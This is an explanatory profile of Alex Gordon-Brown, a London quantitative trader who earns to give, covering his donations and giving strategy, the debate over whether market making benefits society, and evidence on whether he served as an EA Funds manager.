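# Alex Gordon-Brown: trader, donor and writer on earning to give

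## Who is Alex Gordon-Brown, and how did he come to earn to give?

Alex Gordon-Brown is a financial trader in London whose household had given about £1.5 million to charity by late 2023. He belongs to the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. Most people who know his name have heard 80,000 Hours' podcast interview about his job, *Alex Gordon-Brown on making millions for charity each year* (August 2017), or read his essay *10 years of earning to give* (2023). He posted the essay under the initials AGB on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and a year later he noted that it was the second most upvoted post there of all time.

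Nearly everything public about Gordon-Brown's career comes from him. Besides the interview and the essay, the main source is his *AMA* (2024), an "ask me anything" session in which he answered written questions from forum readers. He reported the figures for his income and donations himself, and says he rounded some and gave others from memory.

### Earning to give and the pledge

Earning to give means choosing or keeping a well-paid job in order to donate a large part of the income. The usual argument for it is that someone in a lucrative job may earn enough to pay the salary of at least one charity worker as capable as themselves. If they took a charity job instead, they would displace another applicant, perhaps one nearly as good, and the charity would gain only the difference between the two. A donor can also switch causes much more easily than a specialist can.

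The philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022). Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* describes its main pledge as a public commitment to give at least 10% of one's income, until retirement, to the organisations one believes can use it most effectively. Members can promise more. Under a stricter version, the Further Pledge, a person chooses an allowance to live on and gives away everything above it. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* lists only 22 people under that option, compared with 11,476 lifetime members in total.

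### From a television programme to a trading desk

Gordon-Brown first came across all this in 2010, in his parents' house, watching the BBC's *Daily Politics*. Ord was the guest. He was giving away everything he earned above £18,000 a year and gently suggesting that other people give 10%. "Nice guy," Gordon-Brown remembers thinking. "Pity it'll never catch on." (Ord later replied under the essay that he was glad he had done the programme, since it had been very hard to tell in the early days whether media work achieved anything.)

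Two years after the broadcast, a couple of Gordon-Brown's peers did internships at Giving What We Can, and he did one in finance. As far as he can recall, his internship raised his estimate of what he could earn from about £50,000 a year to about £200,000. At the higher salary, giving away a fifth would mean donating about £40,000 a year instead of £10,000. He graduated in 2013 and took the pledge at 20%, privately aiming to give a good deal more.

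He went to work at Jane Street, a trading firm with an office in London. According to the 2017 interview page, he had been a quantitative trader for three and a half years, so he started around the beginning of 2014. By its own description, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *A big thank you to Jane Street* (2022), the firm trades shares, bonds, options, currencies and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) on more than 200 venues in over 40 countries. Gordon-Brown says he mostly worked on improving the pricing of ETFs that hold shares.

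In 2018 he upended his career for what he calls EA reasons, and he says the derailment had a very large effect on his income and on what he could donate. By November 2023 he was trading at a hedge fund. A year later he described himself as a quantitative trader in London, where he was born. He considers himself lucky to have been born there, because few places are better for his line of work.

Gordon-Brown likes trading. It resembles what he does in his spare time, which is to play games, look for inconsistencies in what other people believe, and exploit them to win. Critics of earning to give tend to picture someone who would rather do something meaningful but has glumly accepted that money matters more. Gordon-Brown says this doesn't describe him, and he doubts that it describes even 20% of the people who earn to give. As a student, he was bothered that the obvious job for him seemed selfish.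 He thought he could either do something directly useful and be miserable, or go into finance and be "happy but worthless". Before he found EA, he planned to work hard through his twenties, retire by 30, and perhaps volunteer after that.

So the idea that his earnings could do good came as "a relief, not a burden". It gave him a reason to feel better about a job he already wanted. His case is therefore weak evidence about whether earning to give can sustain someone who dislikes finance. He doesn't claim otherwise, and he advises people to stop if they feel they are making a heavy sacrifice.

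### The 2017 interview

80,000 Hours, which made the podcast, is a career-advice organisation that grew out of the same movement. Its interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wanted to know what quantitative traders do all day, what they earn, and whether they harm anybody. Quantitative traders use mathematical models and computer programs to buy and sell financial assets. *Earning to give in quantitative trading*, a later 80,000 Hours guide to the career, divides the work between traders, who develop and oversee the strategies, and engineers, who build the systems that collect the data, carry out the trades and track the results. The 2017 page describes the firms as geeky and collaborative, full of mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists, with low staff turnover. Applicants had to show that they could solve problems or puzzles, but they didn't need to know how to code because the firms would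 teach them.

In 2017, 80,000 Hours said that earnings levelled off after five to ten years at between $300,000 and $10 million a year, depending on performance. The later guide gives starting pay of $100,000 to $300,000 and estimates that somebody able to trade at a good firm can expect to average about $1 million a year over a career. The few who become partners can earn more than $10 million, which raises that average considerably.

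The episode's title, which has Gordon-Brown "making millions for charity each year", is wrong, or at least very loose. The text underneath puts his total for his whole career up to then at "hundreds of thousands of pounds". The same text ran under a different headline, 80,000 Hours' *How Alex GB earned millions for charity within years*, which has the same problem. The mistake may come from a sentence near the top of the page, where 80,000 Hours mentions knowing several quantitative traders who can donate over a million dollars a year. 80,000 Hours doesn't say that Gordon-Brown was one of them, and his own later figure of £1.5 million for a household over a decade rules it out.

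### Does the trading itself do any good?

On the podcast, Gordon-Brown judged his trade, market making, "highly likely to be beneficial for the world". Wiblin was less sure but also thought it was probably beneficial.

Suppose a share is worth about £10. A market maker offers to buy it at £9.99 (the bid) and sell it at £10.01 (the ask). The 2p gap is the bid-ask spread. Somebody who needs cash sells the market maker 1,000 shares for £9,990, and ten minutes later a saver buys them for £10,010. The market maker keeps £20, and each customer has in effect paid £10 to avoid waiting for the other. The market maker also risks a loss. If the share had dropped to £9.90 before the saver arrived, the market maker might have had to sell at £9.91 and would have lost £80. Competition narrows the spread. If a rival quotes £9.995 and £10.005, each customer's cost falls from £10 to £5.

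An ETF is a fund that owns a basket of assets, often every share in an index, and whose own shares trade on an exchange all day. A trader who prices ETFs works out what the basket is currently worth and offers to buy and sell the ETF at prices close to that. If the basket is worth £100 per fund share and the ETF is trading at £100.30, the trader can sell the ETF, buy the basket, and earn up to 30p a share before costs. That selling pushes the ETF's price back towards £100, so ordinary savers pay roughly what the holdings are worth. The calculation is harder when some of the holdings trade on a foreign exchange that has closed for the night, because the trader then has to estimate their value.

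Gordon-Brown argued in 2017, as summarised by a listener who questioned him in the *AMA*, that market makers sell things across time in the way that other businesses sell them across space, and that they help buyers and sellers communicate by moving prices in sensible ways. He conceded in the same conversation that market making might be less useful than it used to be, and that one more person going into finance might add little because markets are already so fast and liquid (meaning that people can trade quickly and cheaply).

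Independent evidence supports both the case and the concession. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, report that the move from human dealers to electronic markets clearly and measurably reduced the cost of trading. But most of the reduction seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before Gordon-Brown started around 2014.

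Their own research is about a cost of modern trading, the race for speed. In the earlier example, the market maker was offering shares at £10.01. Suppose public news makes the share worth £10.05. The news reaches everyone's computers at practically the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel the old offer while other firms try to buy at £10.01, and whoever reaches the exchange first gets the 4p. Traders call this sniping. It uncovers no new information, but firms spend heavily on being a few millionths of a second faster. Market makers quote wider spreads to cover their losses from sniping, so ordinary investors end up paying for the race.

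Earlier researchers couldn't measure this well because standard exchange data leave out the orders that arrive too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, including failed orders, for the 350 largest UK-listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. They found about one race a minute in a typical large stock. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the prize averaged about £2. The races made up about a fifth of all trading in the largest stocks, and six firms won 82% of them. The spread on a £10,000 trade was a bit over £3, and roughly 50p of that was the cost of sniping. According to the Bank for International Settlements' summary of the study, the total is about £60 million a year in the UK and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

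Gordon-Brown was trading in London that autumn, but the firms in the study are unnamed, and nothing in it shows whether Jane Street was sniping, getting sniped, or mostly doing neither. ETFs are among the assets that traders race over. Pricing them accurately is a different activity from winning the race, though a firm could easily do both. The study is therefore a reason to doubt that all quantitative trading is good, but it can't show whether his own job was.

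80,000 Hours is less positive about the work than its guest was. It considers the direct effect "likely neutral", so almost all the good a trader does has to come from the donations. The main worry in its older review of the economics literature, *Trading in quantitative hedge funds (for earning to give)*, is that society already has more trading than it needs to get prices right, so extra traders would just be winning money from each other, as in poker. The review also gives the opposing argument, that the market may undersupply the work of finding correct prices, because a trader who uncovers something new about a company gains only part of what the information is worth to everyone else. 80,000 Hours isn't disinterested, as it encourages some people into this career and has been one of the largest recipients of Gordon-Brown's donations. Still, "neutral" seems a fairer description than "highly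 likely to be beneficial" of the effect of an additional trader joining in 2014, given how much of the gain had come earlier and given his own concession.

Gordon-Brown thinks the strongest objection is one he described in 2024: to a layperson, "what you're doing looks awfully similar to what caused the GFC" (the global financial crisis of 2008), and society has not learned the lessons of that disaster. He replies that a great deal has changed. Regulators pushed many of the riskier activities out of banks that governments could not allow to fail and into hedge funds and firms like Jane Street. He says such a firm arguably has better reasons to be careful, because it shouldn't have any claim on public money if it fails. He admits that it was reasonable to ask whether these firms would manage the risks, and whether the public would end up paying if they didn't. But he increasingly sees 2008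 as the outlier as time passes without a repeat.

The argument about incentives is decent, and the older 80,000 Hours review partly supports it. The review blames investment banks for the 2008 crisis and says that hedge funds and quantitative trading are not implicated. The argument about time passing is weaker, because crises on that scale are rare, and a decade and a half without one is about what anyone would expect whether or not the system had become safer.

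His reply also doesn't address the risk that market makers may stop doing their job when people need them most. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, studied firms that had signed agreements to keep markets running. When a single stock plunged, these firms bought from the people rushing to sell. When several stocks plunged together, they joined the selling and left slower traders to do the buying. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices. High-frequency traders did not start the crash, but they amplified it as willing buyers vanished. Neither case was a crisis like that of 2008, but both suggest that the service in the £10 example is worth less in a panic than on an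 ordinary afternoon.

Gordon-Brown's best evidence for having done some good is the spread of exchange-traded funds (ETFs). When he started at Jane Street, he says, almost nobody he spoke to outside the firm knew what an ETF was, or saw the point once he had explained it. By 2024, virtually all the personal finance advice he came across in the UK mentioned ETFs as a cheap, simple way to spread one's savings. He claims only "a very small part" in that change. A reader replied that one could call this finance solving a problem it had created, expensive mutual funds, but thought even those might be an improvement on people picking individual stocks by taste.

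He is less confident about his more recent work. He wrote that it is "much too soon to say anything definitive" about its social effect, and he tries to allow for some chance that he will feel bad when he looks back on it. He didn't describe that work in his answer. A hedge fund may not make markets at all, and if his doesn't, the argument from narrower spreads and better-priced ETFs wouldn't apply to his present job.

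## How much has he given, and how does he decide where it goes?

By November 2023, Gordon-Brown and his wife had given away about £1.5 million in ten years, which he put at 46% of their combined gross income. Over the same period they had spent about £550,000, saved about £550,000 (pensions included) and paid about £700,000 in tax. The four amounts total £3.3 million, which makes the donated share 45.5%. He said he had taken "some liberties" with rounding, which explains the difference, and that he meant the figures only as a rough guide.

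These household figures aren't directly comparable with his pledge, which covered 20% of his own income. But the couple effectively had a single income until 2020, and 46% is more than double what he promised. He worries a little about giving too much. If tax and donations together take too large a share of each extra pound, he has less reason to earn it, "to the detriment of both me and the world". He said in the *AMA* that he was still working on this problem.

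Tax is about 21% of the total, which looks low for people on high incomes. The likely reason is UK tax relief on donations, which has no tight limit, unlike in some countries. Gordon-Brown gave another forum user an example. Someone who earns £250,000 and gives nothing pays roughly £95,000 in tax and keeps £155,000. If the same person gives £185,000, their tax falls to about £20,000 and they keep £45,000. The £185,000 donation therefore leaves them only £110,000 worse off.

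His latest public total appears to be from December 2024, when he put the household's giving at £1.5 million, or just under half its income. He seems to have repeated his 2023 figure without adding donations from the year in between. He had said in 2023 that he wanted to "tilt back towards donations" after several years of building up savings, so the total is probably higher by now, but he hasn't said by how much.

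### Where the money went

Four recipients account for two thirds of the money.

| Recipient | Approximate total | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | £250,000 | Promotes the 10% pledge |
| 80,000 Hours | £250,000 | Gives career advice |
| Against Malaria Foundation | £250,000 | Pays for insecticide-treated bed nets |
| GiveWell's funds | £250,000 | Pass money to charities that GiveWell's researchers judge most cost-effective |
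| Ambitious Impact (AIM), its predecessors and the charities it started | £150,000 | Starts new charities |
| Everyone else | £350,000 | |

He estimates that about 50% of his donations have gone to global poverty, 45% to community building (spending meant to enlarge or strengthen the EA movement) and 5% to everything else. That is roughly £750,000, £675,000 and £75,000 respectively.

The mix in any single year could look quite different. His community-building gifts in particular went up and down with how much other money was around. He supported 80,000 Hours between 2014 and 2018, when he thought of it as a fast-growing startup, and most of his money for Giving What We Can went in around 2021, as it was starting up again. (His wife is involved with the latter's London group, and he says he can't claim to be unbiased about it.)

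He spends about 50 hours a year deciding where to give. He uses half of that time to check whether his reasons for favouring a cause still hold, for instance whether a big new funder has started supporting it, and the other half to assess individual opportunities.

The couple first tried letting each partner allocate half the budget, but they noticed that either could exploit this arrangement. Suppose both want to fund bed nets and one also has a pet project. If that partner can predict that the other will fund the nets anyway, they can put their whole half into the pet project. The nets then get less than either partner would have chosen for the joint budget. By 2024 the couple mostly talked it through and gave by consensus.

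One reader of the 2023 essay asked whether he had considered the "meat eater problem", the worry that people whose lives a charity saves will go on to eat farmed animals that suffer. Answering a similar challenge elsewhere on the forum, Gordon-Brown said that someone who cares about both people and animals should treat them as two goals and split the money. He argues that giving $90 to the best charity for people and $10 to the best one for animals will generally do more for both than giving $100 to a charity chosen as a compromise between the two. He thinks measuring a bed-net charity's exact side effects on animals is mostly a waste of time.

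That works well for a donor who has already decided how much animals matter, but it doesn't help anyone decide. The forum writer he was answering had calculated that the best animal charities do over 100 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Anyone who believed that would have no obvious reason to stop at $10.

### The gifts he thinks did most good

Looking back, Gordon-Brown says his donations with the highest expected value were early ones, either his 2014 gifts to 80,000 Hours or his 2015 gifts to Charity Science, which later became AIM. From memory, he thinks he supplied more than 15% of each organisation's budget in those years.

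In an office of six or seven people, 15% of the budget is about one salary, so a gift of that size can decide whether the organisation hires someone. A donor didn't need a fortune to give that much. Gordon-Brown pointed readers to a recollection by Will MacAskill, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can with Ord. The Centre for Effective Altruism paid starting salaries of £15,000 when it started, and it could pay its staff only because MacAskill lent it his life savings of £7,000.

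Gordon-Brown's donations can't determine whether a big organisation such as GiveWell survives. GiveWell (2026) committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. Everything he has given to its funds over a decade comes to about a thirtieth of 1% of that. The money still buys nets or medicine, and a net protects a child just as well however large the budget is.

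Gordon-Brown also gave to Charity Science, which Joey Savoie describes in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* as an organisation that raised extra money for highly effective charities. Savoie later co-founded a charity that used mobile phones to raise vaccination rates in India, and then Ambitious Impact (AIM). According to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), AIM's staff first research which programmes would do the most good for the money and then recruit founders to run them. One of the resulting charities, LEEP, now protects 46.6 million children from lead paint, according to a page seeking donors for Charity Entrepreneurship, AIM's main programme.

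If a few thousand pounds in 2015 kept all that on course, it was an extraordinary gift, but it's hard to know whether it did. Gordon-Brown is choosing his examples already knowing that they succeeded, another donor might have filled the gap, and paying 15% of one year's budget doesn't earn 15% of the credit for everything that followed. Still, he seems right that early money can matter more, and this also affects his view on when to give.

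### Give now, or invest and give more later?

Gordon-Brown rejects investing his own donations to give a larger sum later because of value drift, a change in his motives that would lead him to give less than he once intended. He thinks that even with efforts to prevent it, his yearly risk of value drift is greater than the return he could expect from shares after inflation.

He didn't put numbers on either. Suppose, as an illustration, that shares return 5% a year after inflation and that each year he has a 6% chance of giving up on giving for good. After ten years, £1 would have grown to £1.63, and the chance that he still wanted to give it away would be 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. The expected donation would be £1.63 × 0.54, or about £0.88, so he would do better to give the £1 today.

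The answer depends heavily on the 6% risk. If the risk is 3% a year, the expected donation after ten years is about £1.20, so waiting is better. The break-even risk is just under 4.8% a year.

Gordon-Brown was still donating eleven years after his pledge, but this is little evidence against a figure like 6% of donors stopping each year. At that rate, about half would still be giving after eleven years. One of his questioners took comfort from seeing him and "many people like you" keep giving, but donors who stop are less visible because they don't usually hold question-and-answer sessions about it.

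Gordon-Brown's record suggests that the risk was real. Around 2021, annoyed by how other people in the movement treated earning to give, he was tempted to keep his money, and he thinks that to some extent he did. The columnist David Brooks had warned in the early days that a young donor in finance would "become more hedge fund, less malaria". Gordon-Brown took the warning seriously and chose his company with it in mind.

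Another reader asked whether he could avoid the problem with a donor-advised fund, an account whose money the donor has irrevocably committed to charity but can invest first and direct to particular charities later. The fund would stop a future Gordon-Brown from spending the money on himself, so the 6% in the example would mostly disappear and the £1 would become £1.63, less fees. As the same reader pointed out, he might still come to choose worse charities, but that is a smaller danger than losing the whole sum.

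His case for giving early would then have to rest on a second argument, which I think is the better one for past years, though it can't be expressed as a percentage. He occasionally looks at what he gave five to ten years earlier and asks whether he would rather have invested it and given it now. By the end of 2024 the answer had never been close to yes, despite a long boom in share prices, because charities had been so short of money in the earlier years that a pound went much further.

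He doesn't know whether he'll feel the same in 2034 about what he gives now. He expects that to depend mostly on what Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, does with its money, and on how much the movement attracts from elsewhere. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that works with Good Ventures, raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion for the year, nearly as much as it had committed over the previous decade. It called this a one-off surge, but expects much more money from other donors in the coming years. By September its staff were asking, in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), whether there would be enough fundable plans for the money available.

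If they are right, a pound given in 2024 probably did more good than one given in 2034 will, because by then billions of other pounds will be available for the best projects. The new money could also pay for research that finds better projects, which would make waiting less of a mistake. So far, though, events support his decision not to wait.

### Backing charities that will probably fail

Gordon-Brown is more willing to gamble on a new charity than a simple expected-value calculation would justify. In a forum discussion about when people should start charities, he considered one with a 40% chance of being twice as good as whatever donors would otherwise fund and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is only 0.8 times that of the alternative, but he would "very likely" want someone to start it anyway, provided the founders could tell whether it was working and would stop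 if it wasn't.

This is because donors don't have to commit all the money at once. Suppose they have £1 million, and the existing option does one unit of good per pound. Giving it all to the new charity produces 800,000 units on average, compared with a million from the existing option. Now suppose they spend £100,000 on a trial first.

- If the charity works (a 40% chance), they give it the other £900,000 as well, and the full £1 million does 2 million units of good.
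- If it fails (a 60% chance), they lose the £100,000 and put the remaining £900,000 into the existing option, for 900,000 units.

The average is 0.4 × 2 million + 0.6 × 900,000, which is 1.34 million units. The bad bet is now 34% better than the safe one. With these odds, the trial could use up to two thirds of the money before the plan stopped being worthwhile.

This result depends on noticing failure. If the trial missed half of the failures and donors put the remaining £900,000 into those too, the average would drop to 1.07 million. If it missed all of them, the average would return to 800,000. Gordon-Brown accepts this, and says he has been happy to give "risky" money to founders he trusts to monitor their work and stop or switch. He says he usually gives nothing to founders he doesn't trust to do so.

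He also thinks it's rare for monitoring to be basically impossible. That seems plausible for a charity that hands out vaccine reminders, because someone can count the vaccinations. It is less obviously true of community building, which has received almost half of his donations. Career advice to a student may not show results for a decade, and even then nobody can be sure what the student would have done without it.

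Charity Entrepreneurship reports that around 20% of its seed-stage charities close within two years, far below the 60% in Gordon-Brown's hypothetical example. The closure rate alone doesn't show whether the programme is good at choosing ideas or whether some weak charities are carrying on when they should stop.

### Why he distrusts one-off grants to individuals

A reader of the *AMA* asked why so much of his money had gone to established institutions. The question surprised Gordon-Brown, who pointed out that 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were hardly established when he backed them. But he agreed that the reader was partly right. He thinks the common EA practice of giving a promising individual a one-off grant is "pretty dysfunctional", and he is reluctant to put much money into it.

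Part of his complaint is that funders spend a lot of time evaluating each applicant, and the applicants go through "pain and heartache". He says most people would rather be employees than contractors, and even contractors have far better job security than somebody living from grant to grant. He also doubts that the results are good enough to make up for these problems. As he understands it, large companies are generally more productive than small ones, up to sizes far bigger than any EA organisation, because they spread their fixed costs and let employees specialise.

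He sometimes makes exceptions for opportunities he is much closer to than other funders are. He also thinks AIM reduces some of these problems about as well as anyone can.

The people who make small grants see the same insecurity and conclude that there should be more funding. EA Funds, a platform that pools donations and has appointed managers choose the grants, made this argument in 2026 when it launched a fund for work on advanced AI. It said that starting something new usually means months of uncertain fundraising, that most people can take a safe job instead, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. Many large funders don't make grants that small. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an older EA Funds pool, also complained that the biggest funder's AI safety grants tended to run from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars into the millions.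 EA Funds expects most of its early grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few to succeed well enough to justify the rest.

EA Funds was raising money when it wrote this, so it had an incentive to make small grants sound essential. The argument is still quite a good reply to Gordon-Brown's point about productivity. A large organisation may get more done per pound, but somebody had to pay for it when it was one person with an idea. His own favourite donations went to organisations at nearly that stage.

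EA Funds more or less agrees with him about the harm to applicants. It admits that those who can't get an answer in time may have to choose safer work, and it lists quick, reliable replies among its top priorities, though it declined to promise a specific speed yet. It also says that its field's greatest shortage is of organisations that can hire people, and that plenty of programmes already find and train individuals. A grant that helps someone start an organisation that will hire people seems easier to defend against his criticisms than one that pays a researcher for six months, after which they have to apply again.

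### What the giving cost him

Gordon-Brown wrote in 2023 that he could have retired that day if his household hadn't donated £1.5 million. If he also hadn't upended his career in 2018, he could have retired several years earlier. He saw little reason to think he would have missed his old target retirement age of 30.

The claim is plausible, though nobody outside the household can check it. By the ratio in his tax example, giving £1.5 million would have cost the couple around £900,000 in take-home pay. Added to the £550,000 they saved, that makes about £1.45 million before investment growth. If they had invested the money instead of donating it, the earliest sums would have had almost a decade to grow in a rising stock market. Whether a family could live on the total in London for the rest of their lives depends on the lifestyle they want.

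In exchange, by his rough conversion, a million dollars went to charities helping people in poor countries and another million to the movement that had persuaded him to help them. Using GiveWell's estimates, Coefficient Giving says its previous funding of a little over $1 billion saved more than 100,000 lives, or roughly one for every $10,000. At that rate, his first million would have saved about a hundred people. The estimate is crude, because his charities weren't exactly the same and some of the funding was for improving lives rather than saving them, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for early retirement to seem the better use of the money.

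Gordon-Brown reached the same conclusion without doing the calculation. He values the freedom he gave up, but struggles to think of any moral or practical argument that it was worth more than what his donations achieved. He asked readers to get in touch if they had one.

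## Did he serve as a fund manager at EA Funds?

Gordon-Brown apparently did not serve as a fund manager at EA Funds. He wasn't on the committees it announced in October 2018, June 2019 and March 2021, or among the managers who explained its grants in 2020. When he introduced himself to forum readers for the *AMA* in 2024, he mentioned his job, his pledge and his donations, but no post at any fund.

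Fund managers recommend grants from other people's donations, whereas Gordon-Brown gives away his own money. The only formal position he clearly held in the movement was a seat on the board of Rethink Charity, from about 2019.

### How the committees worked

EA Funds started with one manager per fund. In October 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the platform, appointed teams of five to manage the LTFF and the EA Community Fund. Nick Beckstead, who had managed both funds, stayed on as an adviser. CEA also renamed the Community Fund the EA Meta Fund. Effective altruists use "meta" to mean community building and similar work.

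CEA expected a team to put more work into finding and checking grants, and to have more time to explain them in public. Five people would also know more potential applicants than one, and more people would learn how to make grants. Donors had been asking for changes, and CEA acknowledged that their feedback had largely inspired the ones it made. CEA left the Global Development Fund with one manager, GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld, as "something of a control group".

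The new teams were to make grants three times a year, in November, February and June. CEA thought the biggest risk was that they would fail to agree or fall into bad group habits, so each team worked out its own way to make decisions. The LTFF's members considered approval voting, in which each person votes for as many applications as they like and those with the most votes win. By the round described in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), they combined independent votes with discussion aimed at consensus.

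In that round, the LTFF had taken applications for about a month when it received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The managers reopened applications for two weeks and gave $875,150 to 21 recipients. The donation was equal to about four fifths of that total, but the managers, not the donor, chose where the money went.

### Who sat on them

| Date | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Meta Fund (later the EA Infrastructure Fund) |
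|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Matt Fallshaw (chair), Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu | Luke Ding (chair), Denise Melchin, Matt Wage, Alex Foster, Tara MacAulay |
| June 2019 | Wage (chair), Toner, Habryka, Zhu | Ding (chair), Melchin, Wage, Foster, Peter McIntyre |
| August to December 2020 | Wage (chair), Toner, Habryka, Adam Gleave, Asya Bergal | Ding, Melchin, Wage, Foster, McIntyre |
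| March 2021 | Bergal (chair), Habryka, Gleave | Jonas Vollmer (acting chair), Max Daniel, Buck Shlegeris, Michelle Hutchinson |

Alex Gordon-Brown is a different person from Alex Zhu and Alex Foster. He wasn't on the Animal Welfare Fund's committee either, and none of the funds listed him as an adviser.

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), Fallshaw left the LTFF and MacAulay left the Meta Fund to focus on her startup. McIntyre, who worked at 80,000 Hours, replaced MacAulay. Zhu left the LTFF early in 2020. In EA Funds' *September 2020* (2020), the LTFF welcomed Gleave and Bergal as permanent members, each after a trial of one grant round. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) listed all five of its managers that December, when they took questions on the EA Forum.

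The grant reports are a useful check on these lists because managers signed the reports. In EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020), Wage, Habryka, Toner and Gleave each argued for particular LTFF grants, and Vollmer, then an adviser, argued for another. Ding, Foster and colleagues (2020) wrote the Meta Fund's August report together, explaining how they divided $838,000 among seven recipients.

They also recorded recusals. McIntyre took no part in evaluating the $300,000 grant to his employer, and Ding took no part in evaluating one to Founders Pledge. The same round included $15,000 for a Rethink Charity project. Nobody recused themselves from that grant, though a Rethink Charity director presumably would have. This is only supporting evidence that Gordon-Brown was not a fund manager, because he may have left Rethink Charity's board by then.

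Some people with backgrounds like his joined these committees. Ding was an early major donor to the movement, and Gleave had earned to give as a quantitative trader. But Jonas_ and Deere (2021), in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, said it seemed helpful to choose people who didn't already have a lot of money to give away, including through "large-scale personal giving". (Jonas_ is the forum name of Vollmer, who had become head of EA Funds.) Gordon-Brown's household gave an average of about £150,000 a year over its first decade, so this preference would probably have counted against him.

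Vollmer and Deere admitted that earlier appointments had been "somewhat ad hoc", with no fixed terms. For the new teams, they ran a private search and received 66 applications from new candidates, whom they assessed on work tests, experience and references. The successful candidates got two-year terms. The funds needed the help, since the LTFF expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, up from $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021).

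They also began inviting guest managers for one or more rounds. Ben Kuhn was the first at the Infrastructure Fund. Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger joined the LTFF for the spring, and Bergal, Habryka and colleagues added Luisa Rodriguez in *July 2021*. EA Funds chose not to keep an up-to-date list of guests on its website and planned to name them in its grant reports instead. A brief guest role after July 2021 is therefore the hardest possibility to rule out, but there is no sign that Gordon-Brown had one. In 2024 he said he had been less involved in the movement for the past few years.

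### The Rethink Charity board

Rethink Charity named "Alexander Gordon-Brown" as one of five new board members. The announcement is undated but probably from 2019, because another of the five, the accountant Travis Cooper, had graduated in 2014 and then spent five years in practice. The other three were Kalista Barter, a fundraiser for farmed-animal charities, Colm Ó Riain of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Gooen, who later became an LTFF guest manager.

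Rethink Charity had been looking for independent directors. It introduced the other four largely through their jobs, but its biography of Gordon-Brown leaves out his trading. It describes him as a longstanding member of the community and mentions only his pledge, earning to give and donations. A seat on the Meta Fund would have been an obvious thing to mention, since the fund mainly made grants to movement-building organisations.

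Rethink Charity said it was expanding the board to improve governance and accountability. Its senior staff commissioned oversight committees within the board, including an executive committee and a budget committee, and set up internal boards to hold each project to its stated goals and deadlines. The charity didn't say which of these Gordon-Brown joined, if any, or how long he would serve, so it isn't clear when he left.

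One of the projects was RC Forward, a platform that lets Canadians get tax relief on donations to effective charities, including foreign ones. Ding and colleagues reported that it had passed on about $1.5 million in 2019 and about $5 million since 2017. Its budget for 2020 was around $200,000, and early that year it began charging donors a 4% fee that was supposed to cover most of its operating costs. At the 2019 level of donations, the fee would raise only about $60,000, less than a third of the budget. Directors checking the budget had reason to ask about the shortfall, since donations would have had to pass $2.5 million for the fee to cover even half.

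Gordon-Brown describes the rest of his participation only in general terms, writing in the *AMA* of a "relatively high level of involvement" in the community during much of the previous decade. The most visible part is the more than 250 forum comments he has written as AGB.

### AI and the long-term future

Gordon-Brown doesn't appear to have published a developed view on AI risk, longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future should be a priority) or the LTFF.

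His donations don't settle the matter. Almost all of them have gone to global poverty and community building, which might suggest little interest in AI. But one of the largest recipients was 80,000 Hours, which Wage described as focused mainly on longtermist causes when the LTFF gave it $100,000 in 2020. Gordon-Brown's support came earlier, though, and he might have valued its career advice without sharing its ranking of the world's problems.

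He distrusts one-off grants to individuals, but the LTFF specialised in small grants of that kind. In EA Funds' September 2020 report, the fund's managers said they planned to keep making them because private donors couldn't easily fund individual researchers. Individuals received eight of that round's 12 grants, but only about 43% of the $394,200.

The fund's managers disagreed about this. At the Long-Term Future Fund's Q&A in December 2020, somebody asked what happened to people when their grants ran out. Gleave replied that most grants were for one-off projects or career changes, so he didn't expect the fund to renew them. He thought it was hard for people to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. But he thought a grant could help someone employers saw as a gamble by giving them time to build up work to show. Bergal was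 keener on independent researchers, because AI safety organisations had so few openings that good people were missing out. Habryka was "pretty worried" about the insecurity and said the managers hadn't found a great solution.

Gordon-Brown's doubts about these grants wouldn't have made him an outsider on the committee, because Gleave's position was fairly close to his. EA Funds closed the LTFF in 2026 and launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

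Gordon-Brown has said more about whether to work on a cause directly or recruit other people, a question that matters whichever cause a person favours. Someone on the forum had suggested that recruiting looks worse if you later change your mind about which cause is best, because many of your recruits may not follow you. Gordon-Brown replied that this is actually an argument for recruiting.

In his example, you can spend 2015 either working on cause P or recruiting. You recruit, expecting your year to produce two years of work by other people. By 2020 you have decided that cause Q is ten times as important as P, but only a quarter of your recruits have moved to it with you. That leaves six months of work on Q, which is worth five years on P. Recruiting has done five times as much good as the year of direct work would have, instead of the twice as much you expected.

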